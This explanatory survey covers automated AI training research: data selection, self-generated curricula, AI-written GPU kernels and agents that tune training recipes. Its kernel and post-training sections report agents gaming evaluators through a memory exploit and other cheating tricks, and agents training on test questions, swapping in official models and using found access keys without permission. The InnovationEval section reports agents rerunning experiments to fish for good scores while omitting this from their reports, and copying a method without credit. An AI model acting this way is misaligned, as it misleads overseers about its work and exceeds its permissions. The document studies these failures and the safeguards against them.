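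On the small track of DataComp, a contest to choose training data for image-and-text models, the method improved on the previous record by about as much as that record had improved on random data. The target examples resembled the contest's test tasks, so some of the gain may not extend to other uses. When used to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Gemma-2B, the method raised accuracy on a set of reasoning problems from 35.2% to 36.7%, and on MMLU from 41.2% to 42.5%. The method showed signs of overfitting here, which is unsurprising given 270,679 adjustable counts and only a handful of target examples.

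Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to set a learning-rate schedule, which performed only as well as one found by grid search. In a third test, they altered a small part of an image classifier's training data to lower its accuracy as much as possible, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The three tests used different models and baselines, but the results are consistent with the idea that data has more room for improvement, and for damage, than a well-tuned schedule.

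### Environments that adapt to the learner

Other systems create new tasks instead of choosing from a fixed pool. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a designer network that builds mazes for a learner. If the designer's only goal were to make the learner fail, it could build mazes with no way out. PAIRED therefore adds a second learner and rewards the designer for the difference between their scores:

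$$\text{designer's reward} = \text{second learner's score} - \text{first learner's score}$$

If the second learner scores 0.9 and the first scores 0.3, the designer gets a reward of 0.6. It gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both learners fail, or a trivial one, which both solve. The designer does best with solvable mazes that the first learner has not mastered. Agents trained this way solved some difficult human-designed mazes that agents trained on random mazes could not.

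In 2021 Minqi Jiang and colleagues then got better results with a simpler method, which generated mazes at random, kept the ones that seemed to leave the most room for improvement, and trained the agent on those again. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that on several tasks, leading methods of this kind did no better than training on plain random environments. The scores meant to measure room for improvement mostly tracked how often the agent already succeeded.

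### Language models that write their own problems

In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues published Absolute Zero, in which one language model both writes and solves programming problems. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them from the others. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, it might have to find the output for 4, or an input that gives 11. A Python interpreter checks the answer. The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for writing them:

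$$r_{\text{write}} = 1 - p \quad\text{if } p > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one that is never solved earns nothing.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights by 10.2 points on mathematics and programming tests. The "zero" means that this stage of training used no problems written by people, although the model had already been pretrained on human text. Gains on Qwen models also need careful interpretation, because training can bring out ability that a model already has without teaching it anything. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues raised a related Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points using random rewards. Absolute Zero's gain on Llama-3.1-8B was only about 3 points.

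R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match this one, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which is highest when half the answers match. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 on general reasoning. *SPADE* (2026) describes another system with a similar reward for problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

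The 2026 successors extend this approach. *SPADE* uses synthetic environments that a computer can run, and *J-Zero* adds a judge to the challenger and solver. Research agents can also assemble post-training data, and in the SEAL method a model writes its own fine-tuning examples. In all these systems the model makes more of the decisions about its own data, but people still write the reward that defines a good problem.

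In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) started with two randomly initialized networks instead of a pretrained model. One network wrote small programs, and the other learned to predict the bytes those programs produced. Neither trained on natural data, yet the second network's loss on several natural datasets fell predictably as self-play compute increased. This is better evidence that a model can learn something new from self-made tasks, though Cowsik and Dolev describe it as an initial proof of concept, not a replacement for text.

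### How self-made curricula fail

A model that writes its own problems can drift towards easy ones. Its success rate then climbs towards 100% while its score on a fixed set of outside questions stays flat. Under GRPO, learning stops when all the answers in every group are correct, because every advantage is then zero. It also stops if the problems become impossible and the success rate falls to zero. The share of groups in which every answer earns the same reward is therefore a useful warning sign. Rewards for intermediate difficulty, like those in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, are meant to prevent both problems.

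Errors in self-checking are harder to detect from inside the system. Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's majority answers against a stronger model's and found that the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so more than a third of the answers the solver was then learning from were wrong. The challenger's reward can make this worse, because it favors questions that split the solver's answers in half, and a badly worded question with no right answer may do that too. Agreement among answers can stay high even when accuracy falls, so a team should independently check a sample of each round's answers. Running code can do this automatically, but only for problems that code can settle. SPICE, a 2025 system from Meta, lets the challenger take questions and answers from documents that the solver cannot see.

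A curriculum can lose diversity unnoticed while its difficulty and accuracy still look fine. A challenger that finds one rewarding type of question may keep producing variations of it. R-Zero penalises questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch, and a rise in that overlap is the simplest sign that diversity is falling. But a question about trains and one about water tanks can share almost no words and still need the same equation. A later paper, R-Diverse, calls this a "diversity illusion". To detect it, a team has to group questions by the method needed to solve them, compare the groups across rounds, and test the solver on several outside subjects. If scores rise in one subject and stall or fall in the others, the curriculum has probably narrowed.

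## Speeding up the code that training runs on

Code is the easiest part of training to automate because a faster program is quick to test and much easier to check than practice questions a model writes for itself, where wrong answers can go unnoticed. Engineers run the old and new programs on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both. If the outputs match, the new program changes how long training takes but not what the model learns, so engineers don't need to check whether the gain survives fine-tuning. Each test takes seconds or minutes, compared with a day and a half for one of Hugging Face's trials.

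### What a kernel does

A programmer can organise a kernel's matrix multiplication in different ways without changing the result. A GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so a good kernel fetches each number as few times as possible. It splits the matrices into tiles and copies each tile into a small, fast memory next to the processors. With tiles of 128 × 128 numbers, the chip uses each number 128 times per fetch.

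Larger tiles require less fetching but may not fit in the chip's fast memory. A tile size that doesn't divide the matrix evenly also wastes work. With 128-row tiles, for example, a 4,100-row matrix fills 32 tiles and needs a 33rd for the last four rows. The best tile size therefore depends on both the matrix and the chip.

A kernel can also fuse several operations. If three separate kernels scale, shift and round a list of numbers, each reads and writes the whole list. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, which takes about a third of the time if memory is the bottleneck. Libraries such as PyTorch include good kernels for common operations, but new chips and architectures keep creating combinations that no library covers.

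### AlphaEvolve's search loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that searches for better code. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent program from an archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
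2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. Have a language model propose edits to the parent.
4. Apply the edits, run the evaluator, and store the new program with its scores in the archive.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The evaluator can run easy tests first and harder ones only on programs that pass, which saves time on broken code. The archive keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search can return to an approach that looked worse at first. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, edited at most 20 lines and needed millions.

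### From a faster kernel to a shorter run

Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the 23% is an average gain over expert-designed rules.

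A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 ≈ 81% of the original time, a saving of about 19%. If that shortens the whole run by 1%, the kernel took up about 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5% of the original run time. The researcher Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the running time improved by 23%. If he meant that the time fell by 23%, the share was about 4%. Rounding matters more, because "1%" could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the share could be between about 3% and 8%. All these shares are plausible for one kernel among many.

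The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

and the share of time saved is *p*(1 − 1/*s*). The table shows the saving for different values of *p* and *s*.

| Kernel's share of the run | 1.23 times as fast | 2 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
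| 25% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 15% | 40% | 80% |

Before starting a search, a team should therefore measure how much of its training time each kernel takes.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) predicted that gains from AI-written kernels would compound, because smarter systems would write better kernels and so make their successors cheaper to train. Amdahl's law limits this effect. After AlphaEvolve's improvement, the Gemini kernel still took up about 4% of the run, so later improvements to that kernel could save no more than that. Further gains have to come from other kernels, and improving each of those can save at most its own share of the run.

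Even so, a 1% saving can easily justify a search. Testing 5,000 candidates for ten minutes each on one GPU would take about 830 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the language model. One percent of SmolLM3's main run is about 2,800 GPU-hours, and the largest developers' runs use far more. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The system sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%, but the announcement does not include the resulting saving for a full training run.

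A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* update (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's chips but gave no new figure for Gemini's training. The most striking training result came from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites". The model's quality also improved, so the search changed more than the code's speed, and the result needs the same checks as any other architecture search, including comparison with a well-tuned baseline.

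### Benchmarks for kernels

In early 2025, language models wrote kernels that beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average in *KernelBench* (2025), a collection of PyTorch programs to speed up. Kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applied stricter correctness tests and let PyTorch use TF32, a faster but less precise way of multiplying matrices on Nvidia chips. GPT-5.5's figure fell to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any difficulty level. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% also increased peak memory use, which can force a team to train with smaller batches.

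A fixed hardware limit avoids the problem of a weak software baseline. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculated the shortest time in which Nvidia's B200 GPU could complete each of 235 tasks, given the arithmetic and data involved. They call this limit the speed of light (SOL). If the limit is *t*ₛₒₗ, the baseline takes *t*_b and the new kernel takes *t*ₖ, the score is

$$S=\frac{t_b-t_{\text{SOL}}}{(t_k-t_{\text{SOL}})+(t_b-t_{\text{SOL}})}$$

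A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 2 milliseconds and the baseline is 10, a kernel that takes 4 milliseconds scores 8 / (2 + 8) = 0.8.

The tasks come from 124 AI models. In 46 of the tasks, the kernel performs a backward pass, which calculates gradients and is needed only for training. In the rest, it performs a forward pass, which is needed both for training and for using a finished model.

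### CompoundingKernel and the limit on measurement

Four public leaderboards cover the benchmark's tasks. On 11 November 2026, a system from Amazon was first on three of them, scoring 0.823 for single operations, 0.819 for fused operations and 0.910 for low-precision arithmetic. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its designers, reports that the system's kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline (geometric mean), though two were slower. The fourth leaderboard covers operations used in running finished models. The system described in *ForgeKernel* (2026) led it on 30 October with a score of 0.815.

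CompoundingKernel's loop resembles AlphaEvolve's. A language model, the controller, reads the archive, picks a parent kernel and gives an agent one direction to try. The agent edits, compiles and tests the code until it has a correct kernel. The controller and agents all use Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights stay fixed, and none of them has access to the official scores.

The archive let the search recover from setbacks. On one task, the kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller ordered a rewrite of the attention step. The first attempt was only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline. Two attempts later, an agent had moved the new attention step into a better kernel, raising the speedup to 13.97 times, and it eventually reached 27.36 times. A search that kept only the fastest kernel would have discarded the rewrite. Across all the tasks, about a third of the best kernels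 had an ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the fastest kernel at the time.

With over a thousand agents running, the main bottleneck was reliable measurement. Each timing needs sole use of a GPU, because other work on the chip would distort the result. Early in the run, agents kept GPUs reserved while they compiled code and waited for other programs to start. Every GPU had a queue, yet was busy only about 13% of the time on average. Moving compilation out of the reserved time, along with several other fixes, raised the number of candidates tested per hour 3.6-fold.

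A comparison with a simpler, hand-coded controller supports this diagnosis. In the same amount of time, the language-model controller produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts and found the better kernel on 35 of 38 tasks. When Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, it found the better kernel on only 15. Its advantage came from keeping the GPUs supplied with work, not from making better individual choices. The researchers have not yet varied the number of agents, which would test the bottleneck directly.

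Later attempts also improved the score less. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain, so a team that doesn't need first place can stop much earlier.

### Which kernels have reached real training

These kernels can score well on benchmarks without anyone using them to train models. Other systems come closer to practical use. *KernelEvolve* (2025) comes from Meta, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system for post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes kernels for TPUs.

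| Source | Gain | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Kernel 23% faster; total training time down 1% | Gemini's training |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Matrix multiplication takes 6.55% less time | Matrix sizes common in language models, as part of a post-training system |
| *KernelEvolve* | 1.5 to 2 times as fast in a case study | Meta's production workloads |
| Wang and colleagues | Matches kernels that experts tuned by hand | Benchmark tasks and workloads from open-source models |
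| Qu and colleagues | 4.4 times as fast | Benchmark |

Only the Gemini figure includes the effect on a whole training run, and it is the smallest in the table. Even if matrix multiplication took up half of a post-training run, the T-Rex saving would shorten the run by only about 3%. Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in software that serves finished models, but they expect a smaller gain there because such software already uses well-tuned kernels. The training code at large developers also uses well-tuned kernels.

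### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A search can also find mistakes in its evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

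Qu and colleagues attribute the problem to reused memory. An evaluator may first run the original program to get the correct answer, then release the memory that held it, which doesn't erase the contents. If the new kernel's output is stored in the same memory, the correct answer is already there, so a kernel that calculates nothing can pass the test in almost no time. A search that selects for speed will keep that kernel and build on it.

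A huge speed-up doesn't prove cheating, because the baseline may be very slow. One of CompoundingKernel's official results is 1,062 times as fast as the baseline. Comparing a kernel's running time with the minimum time the hardware allows is more informative, since no legitimate kernel can beat that limit if it is calculated correctly.

Later evaluations added other safeguards. In *SOL-ExecBench*, each kernel runs in a separate process, the GPU's clock speed is fixed, and the evaluator clears the fast memory before each timing so that leftover data can't speed up the kernel. A program also scans the code for known tricks. Lin and colleagues needed these measures because they flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for cheating. Sakana's researchers responded with a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange,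 Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tests kernels under more varied conditions, including backward passes. Anyone using Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels still has to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) filtered it by taking the fastest kernel for each task and moving to the next fastest whenever a review found cheating or code that merely called PyTorch.

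CompoundingKernel has 12 checks, some of which Qu and colleagues added after their agents found new tricks. For example, some kernels timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest, which the researchers then banned. For a while, a fault in the scorer also let it pass kernels that had completed only some of the tests. Careful checking is especially important because the median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, and people can't review kernels of that length as fast as agents write them.

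Checking for rounding errors may matter most for training. An early kernel for the backward pass of an attention block was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official test. But it used low-precision arithmetic, and its errors grew with the size of the matrices until it failed on sizes outside the official set. Fixing this reduced the speed-up to 4.17 times, although later versions reached 15.2 times. In a training run, such errors would enter the gradients and could slowly damage the model without causing a crash. A team should test a new kernel on its own matrix sizes, then train with the old and new kernels from the same saved state and compare the loss and the time per step.

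## Handing the whole training recipe to research agents

Research agents can now improve a whole training recipe by combining and tuning methods people have already published. In one 2026 test, four agents trained a small language model to the level of its developer's official version. When other researchers gave agents a similar number of GPU-hours to invent a training method, the best one produced 15% of the gain from a method that people had designed.

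### The autoresearch loop

An agent that can edit the whole training script can change the network, the update rule, the batch size and the schedule, as well as the kernels. The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Only three of its files matter (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second is the training script, which the agent may edit freely. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. In a loop like the one Jain and colleagues used, the agent edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit only if the loss on validation text falls.

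Each trial is limited to five minutes, so one GPU completes about 12 an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The time limit makes trials comparable even when the agent changes the size of the network. It also makes the result depend on the hardware, because a faster GPU completes more steps in five minutes and a different network may then perform best.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on company data after 37 experiments. A gain that large after so few experiments may be due more to how much room the starting recipe left for improvement than to the agent's ability.

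Critics objected that this was just automated hyperparameter search. One commenter on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes much faster if someone had listed the settings to search. Karpathy conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent defaults to something like tuning. In a second round, he told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project for fast training. Most of what it found was tuning, but it also wrote code for new connections in the network, and some of these helped. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

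Both sides have a point, since a Bayesian search can find a better batch size without a language model but can't add a connection that nobody included in its search space. Another commenter suggested giving the agent an ordinary search program to tune the numerical settings, so the agent could focus on the structure.

The 11% gain on a larger model is better evidence than the 20 successful trials, because five-minute trials have the same short-horizon bias as learned optimizers.

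### What 1,197 trials contained

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept a complete record of searches like this on three tasks. Each agent had a speciality, such as architecture, data or the update rule, and could read about the others' earlier trials. No human chose experiments or repaired failed ones once a search had started.

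| Task | Starting score | Final score | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: lowest loss from a model that fits in 16 MB | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: best test score within a fixed training time | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10: shortest time to 96% accuracy on small photographs | 26.4 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 97 | 4 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 (less than 4%) set a new best. Another 592 ran correctly but did not help. The remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

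The gain on NanoChat is the largest, at 38.7%, but some of it came from fixing a starting recipe that ran slowly on the researchers' machines. An agent noticed that the attention layers were using slow code and switched them to a faster version. Later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens. Karpathy warns in his notes on autoresearch that this attention pattern can be very inefficient on some hardware, and recommends the same replacement. The starting score also came from a single run. The agents gained 0.8% and 4.6% on the other two tasks, which began from public recipes that people had already optimized heavily.

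Ning and colleagues also compared ways of organising the agents, running one search of 200 trials for each. On Parameter Golf, ten specialists with a shared record lowered the loss by 0.0079, ten identical agents by 0.0065, and a single agent by 0.0056. Without the record of earlier trials, the reduction was only 0.0036. One search per arrangement is too few to rank the first three, but the last result suggests that agents learn from earlier failures. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, with ten specialists finishing 18 trials an hour and the single agent about two.

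### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a GPT-style model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28. On the optimizer track, entrants may change only the update rule, its settings, the schedule and the starting weights, and the recipe that needs the fewest steps wins. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled even to reproduce known speedrun improvements when given detailed hints.

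A year later, agents were beating the human record. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. They made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. The better one needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 at the time. Its recipe relied on methods that people had recently posted to the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in a separate test, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

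The company ran a larger test in August 2026 and cut off access to the internet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, each run with eight H200 GPUs. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The agents knew that a better recipe existed but not what it was. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so it closed

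$$\frac{3{,}290-2{,}726}{3{,}290-2{,}600}=\frac{564}{690}\approx 81.7\%$$

of the gap to the human record. The table gives results for five of the models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
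| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The final results partly reflect how long each run lasted. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after a day. At that point, two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The test separates strong models from weak ones, but the first day's results vary too much to show which of the top two is better.

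The 81.7% figure also depends on the human record, which was still awaiting acceptance. Prime Intellect's test was stricter than the contest's, and the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass it instead of 3,250. If the human record also needed 40 more steps under the stricter test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. Other versions of the speedrun give much lower figures. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, where agents with about 2.7 days and no internet recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

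To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe exactly at the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. The margin is therefore about 3.1 standard errors, which makes one standard error 0.00141 / 3.1 ≈ 0.00045. Averaging eight runs divides the noise by √8, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If an agent kept every edit that gave a slightly lower loss in one run, most of those improvements would be due to the seed.

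The models tried similar ideas, and those that handled this noise well got the best results. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful normalisation step because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds, removed changes that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas once the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

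Agents sometimes worked on the mathematics before using a GPU. Kimi K3 looked for better coefficients for the step in Muon that sets all the singular values of an update to about 1. The standard coefficients left them between 0.68 and 1.13, and Kimi K3 found new ones that brought them all within 0.001 of 1. But the trained model's loss was slightly higher with the new coefficients (3.2890) than with the old ones (3.2868). A difference that small could be noise, but there was no sign of the expected improvement.

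None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Without internet access, the models could still use what they had learned in training, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. The score also counts steps, not hours.

The search is a poor way to save compute on models this small. Fable 5 ran 811 experiments on eight GPUs over 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, and its recipe needs 17% fewer steps. Even if each step took as long as before, it would take about 4,770 further runs (811 / 0.17) to recover the compute. The search could recover its compute much sooner if the recipe also worked on large models, which the speedrun does not test.

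### Tuning a model for one test

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), each agent gets a pretrained model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one set of questions. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training code. The benchmark uses four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and covers seven subjects, including mathematics, coding and medical advice.

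The researchers compare the results with the developers' official versions of the same models. They weight each subject by

$$\frac{1}{\text{official score}-\text{pretrained score}}$$

With these weights, the share of the overall gap an agent closes equals the average share it closes across the seven subjects. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer scores, including those of its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2.

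| Model or agent | Weighted score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Pretrained models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official versions | 51.1 | 100% |

The early scores were less impressive than they looked, because putting examples in the prompt, with no training, scored 18.1, only about five points below the best agent in the original test. Progress since then has been fast but uneven across subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 111% of the gap on function calling, which tests whether a model can write correct commands for other software, but only 21% on competition mathematics. Function calling has a strict format that a small model can learn in a few hours, while competition mathematics depends much more on ability that takes longer training to build.

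Agents can beat the official version of a model on a narrow target. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for the official model. Google had to make its model useful for many purposes, though, while the agent worked on that one test.

Some of the improvement came from giving agents better access to what people already know. TrainExplorer first builds a library from over 300 papers on post-training, then chooses methods from it and changes one part of the recipe at a time. It scored 39.0, while the same language model without the system scored 31.7. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 written workflows based on human experience, which raised its score from 23.2 to 26.9. That gain is hard to interpret because the baseline varies by as much. Other researchers measured GPT-5.4 without the workflows at 19.0 and 20.2. The same workflows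 helped a weaker model more, raising its score from 12.1 to 19.6.

Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded the official model instead of training their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. A second language model checks each run for data contamination and swapped models. A flagged run gets the pretrained model's score.

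### Matching an official model

PostTrainBench lets an agent train a separate model for each subject. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which one model had to improve in six areas at once. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, started from the pretrained Qwen3-4B. They shared their results and trained models, and people gave them no research advice. After 104 hours and about $12,000, their model had the following average scores.

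| Model | Tests the agents could use | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen3-4B | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official version, July 2025 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The hidden tests cover the same abilities with different questions, and the agents did not know about them. This rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, but the agents' model may still favor those six abilities over others that the official model also has to cover. Its small lead over the official model is best treated as a tie, because under the settings that the agents used during their search, their model scored 66.1 and the official one 66.4.

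The agents' recipe was a sequence of known methods. They fine-tuned the model on public examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, merged weights from different agents' models, and trained the result on its own best answers. Zhou and colleagues had supplied starter code for most of these methods. The agents could not call a stronger model for help, but stronger models had written much of the public training data. The official model was also more than a year old, so the agents could use newer data and research. The recipe is still an impressive piece of engineering, since the agents had to choose the data, order the stages and decide which of their models to build on.

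A team of four copies explored less than one might expect, because all four agents settled on the same collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. Later alternatives scored lower. The agents caught examples that were too long, too easy or badly formatted, but rarely checked whether the answers were right. A person supervising such a team could add the most by proposing a different starting point and checking a sample of the data.

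### Inventing a method

Athanor's agents had about 3,300 GPU-hours. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents nearly as many and got a very different result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to develop a new post-training technique. The researchers compare the agent's technique with one from a recent paper that the tested model has never seen. In the first test, the comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

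Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If a test score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs with the same recipe will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though the recipe is no better. The transcripts show that both models had recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Prime Intellect's test prevents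 this by averaging eight runs. Without such a rule, a team has to retrain with the agent's final recipe on new seeds and use the average score.

Newer models did better, but they had probably read the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially copying SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when given the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as finding it.

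InnovationEval has so far used only one technique, with others planned. Its result agrees with the speedrun, where agents improved the recipe a great deal without inventing anything fundamental. In the speedrun and in Athanor, agents could score highly by combining known methods, and could use each small improvement to decide what to try next. In InnovationEval, the strong baseline already included known methods, so more tuning brought little. A team that has not yet tried the published methods on its own problem can expect more from an agent than one that has tried them all.

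### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, had post-trained Luna, the smallest, as part of the company's production work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, selected GPUs and ran the training script, given only a short prompt.

According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said in a presentation that Sol had adapted Luna's recipe from the path and settings of Sol's own post-training. Shi added that a senior research team would normally do this work. The instructions to Sol covered the settings, choosing GPUs, launching the script and checking the run.

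Sol therefore had an even better starting point than Athanor's agents, since it could adapt a recipe that had already worked on a closely related model. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes Nikola Jurkovic's reply to OpenAI's announcement, whose understanding was that Sol had received only a small task. Judging the quality of Sol's work would require a second version of Luna, post-trained by people with the same compute. Without one, the case is good evidence that a model can run an established procedure in a company's own systems, but it can't show that the recipe improved.

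OpenAI also has an internal set of research tasks, such as repairing training systems, speeding up kernels and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 percentage points higher on these tasks than GPT-5.5. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Whether the recipe works at other sizes

An agent's recipe may work well only with the model, data and hardware used in its trials. Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun, which uses a model with only 124 million weights, would work at larger scales. The model in Athanor was larger but still had only 4 billion weights.

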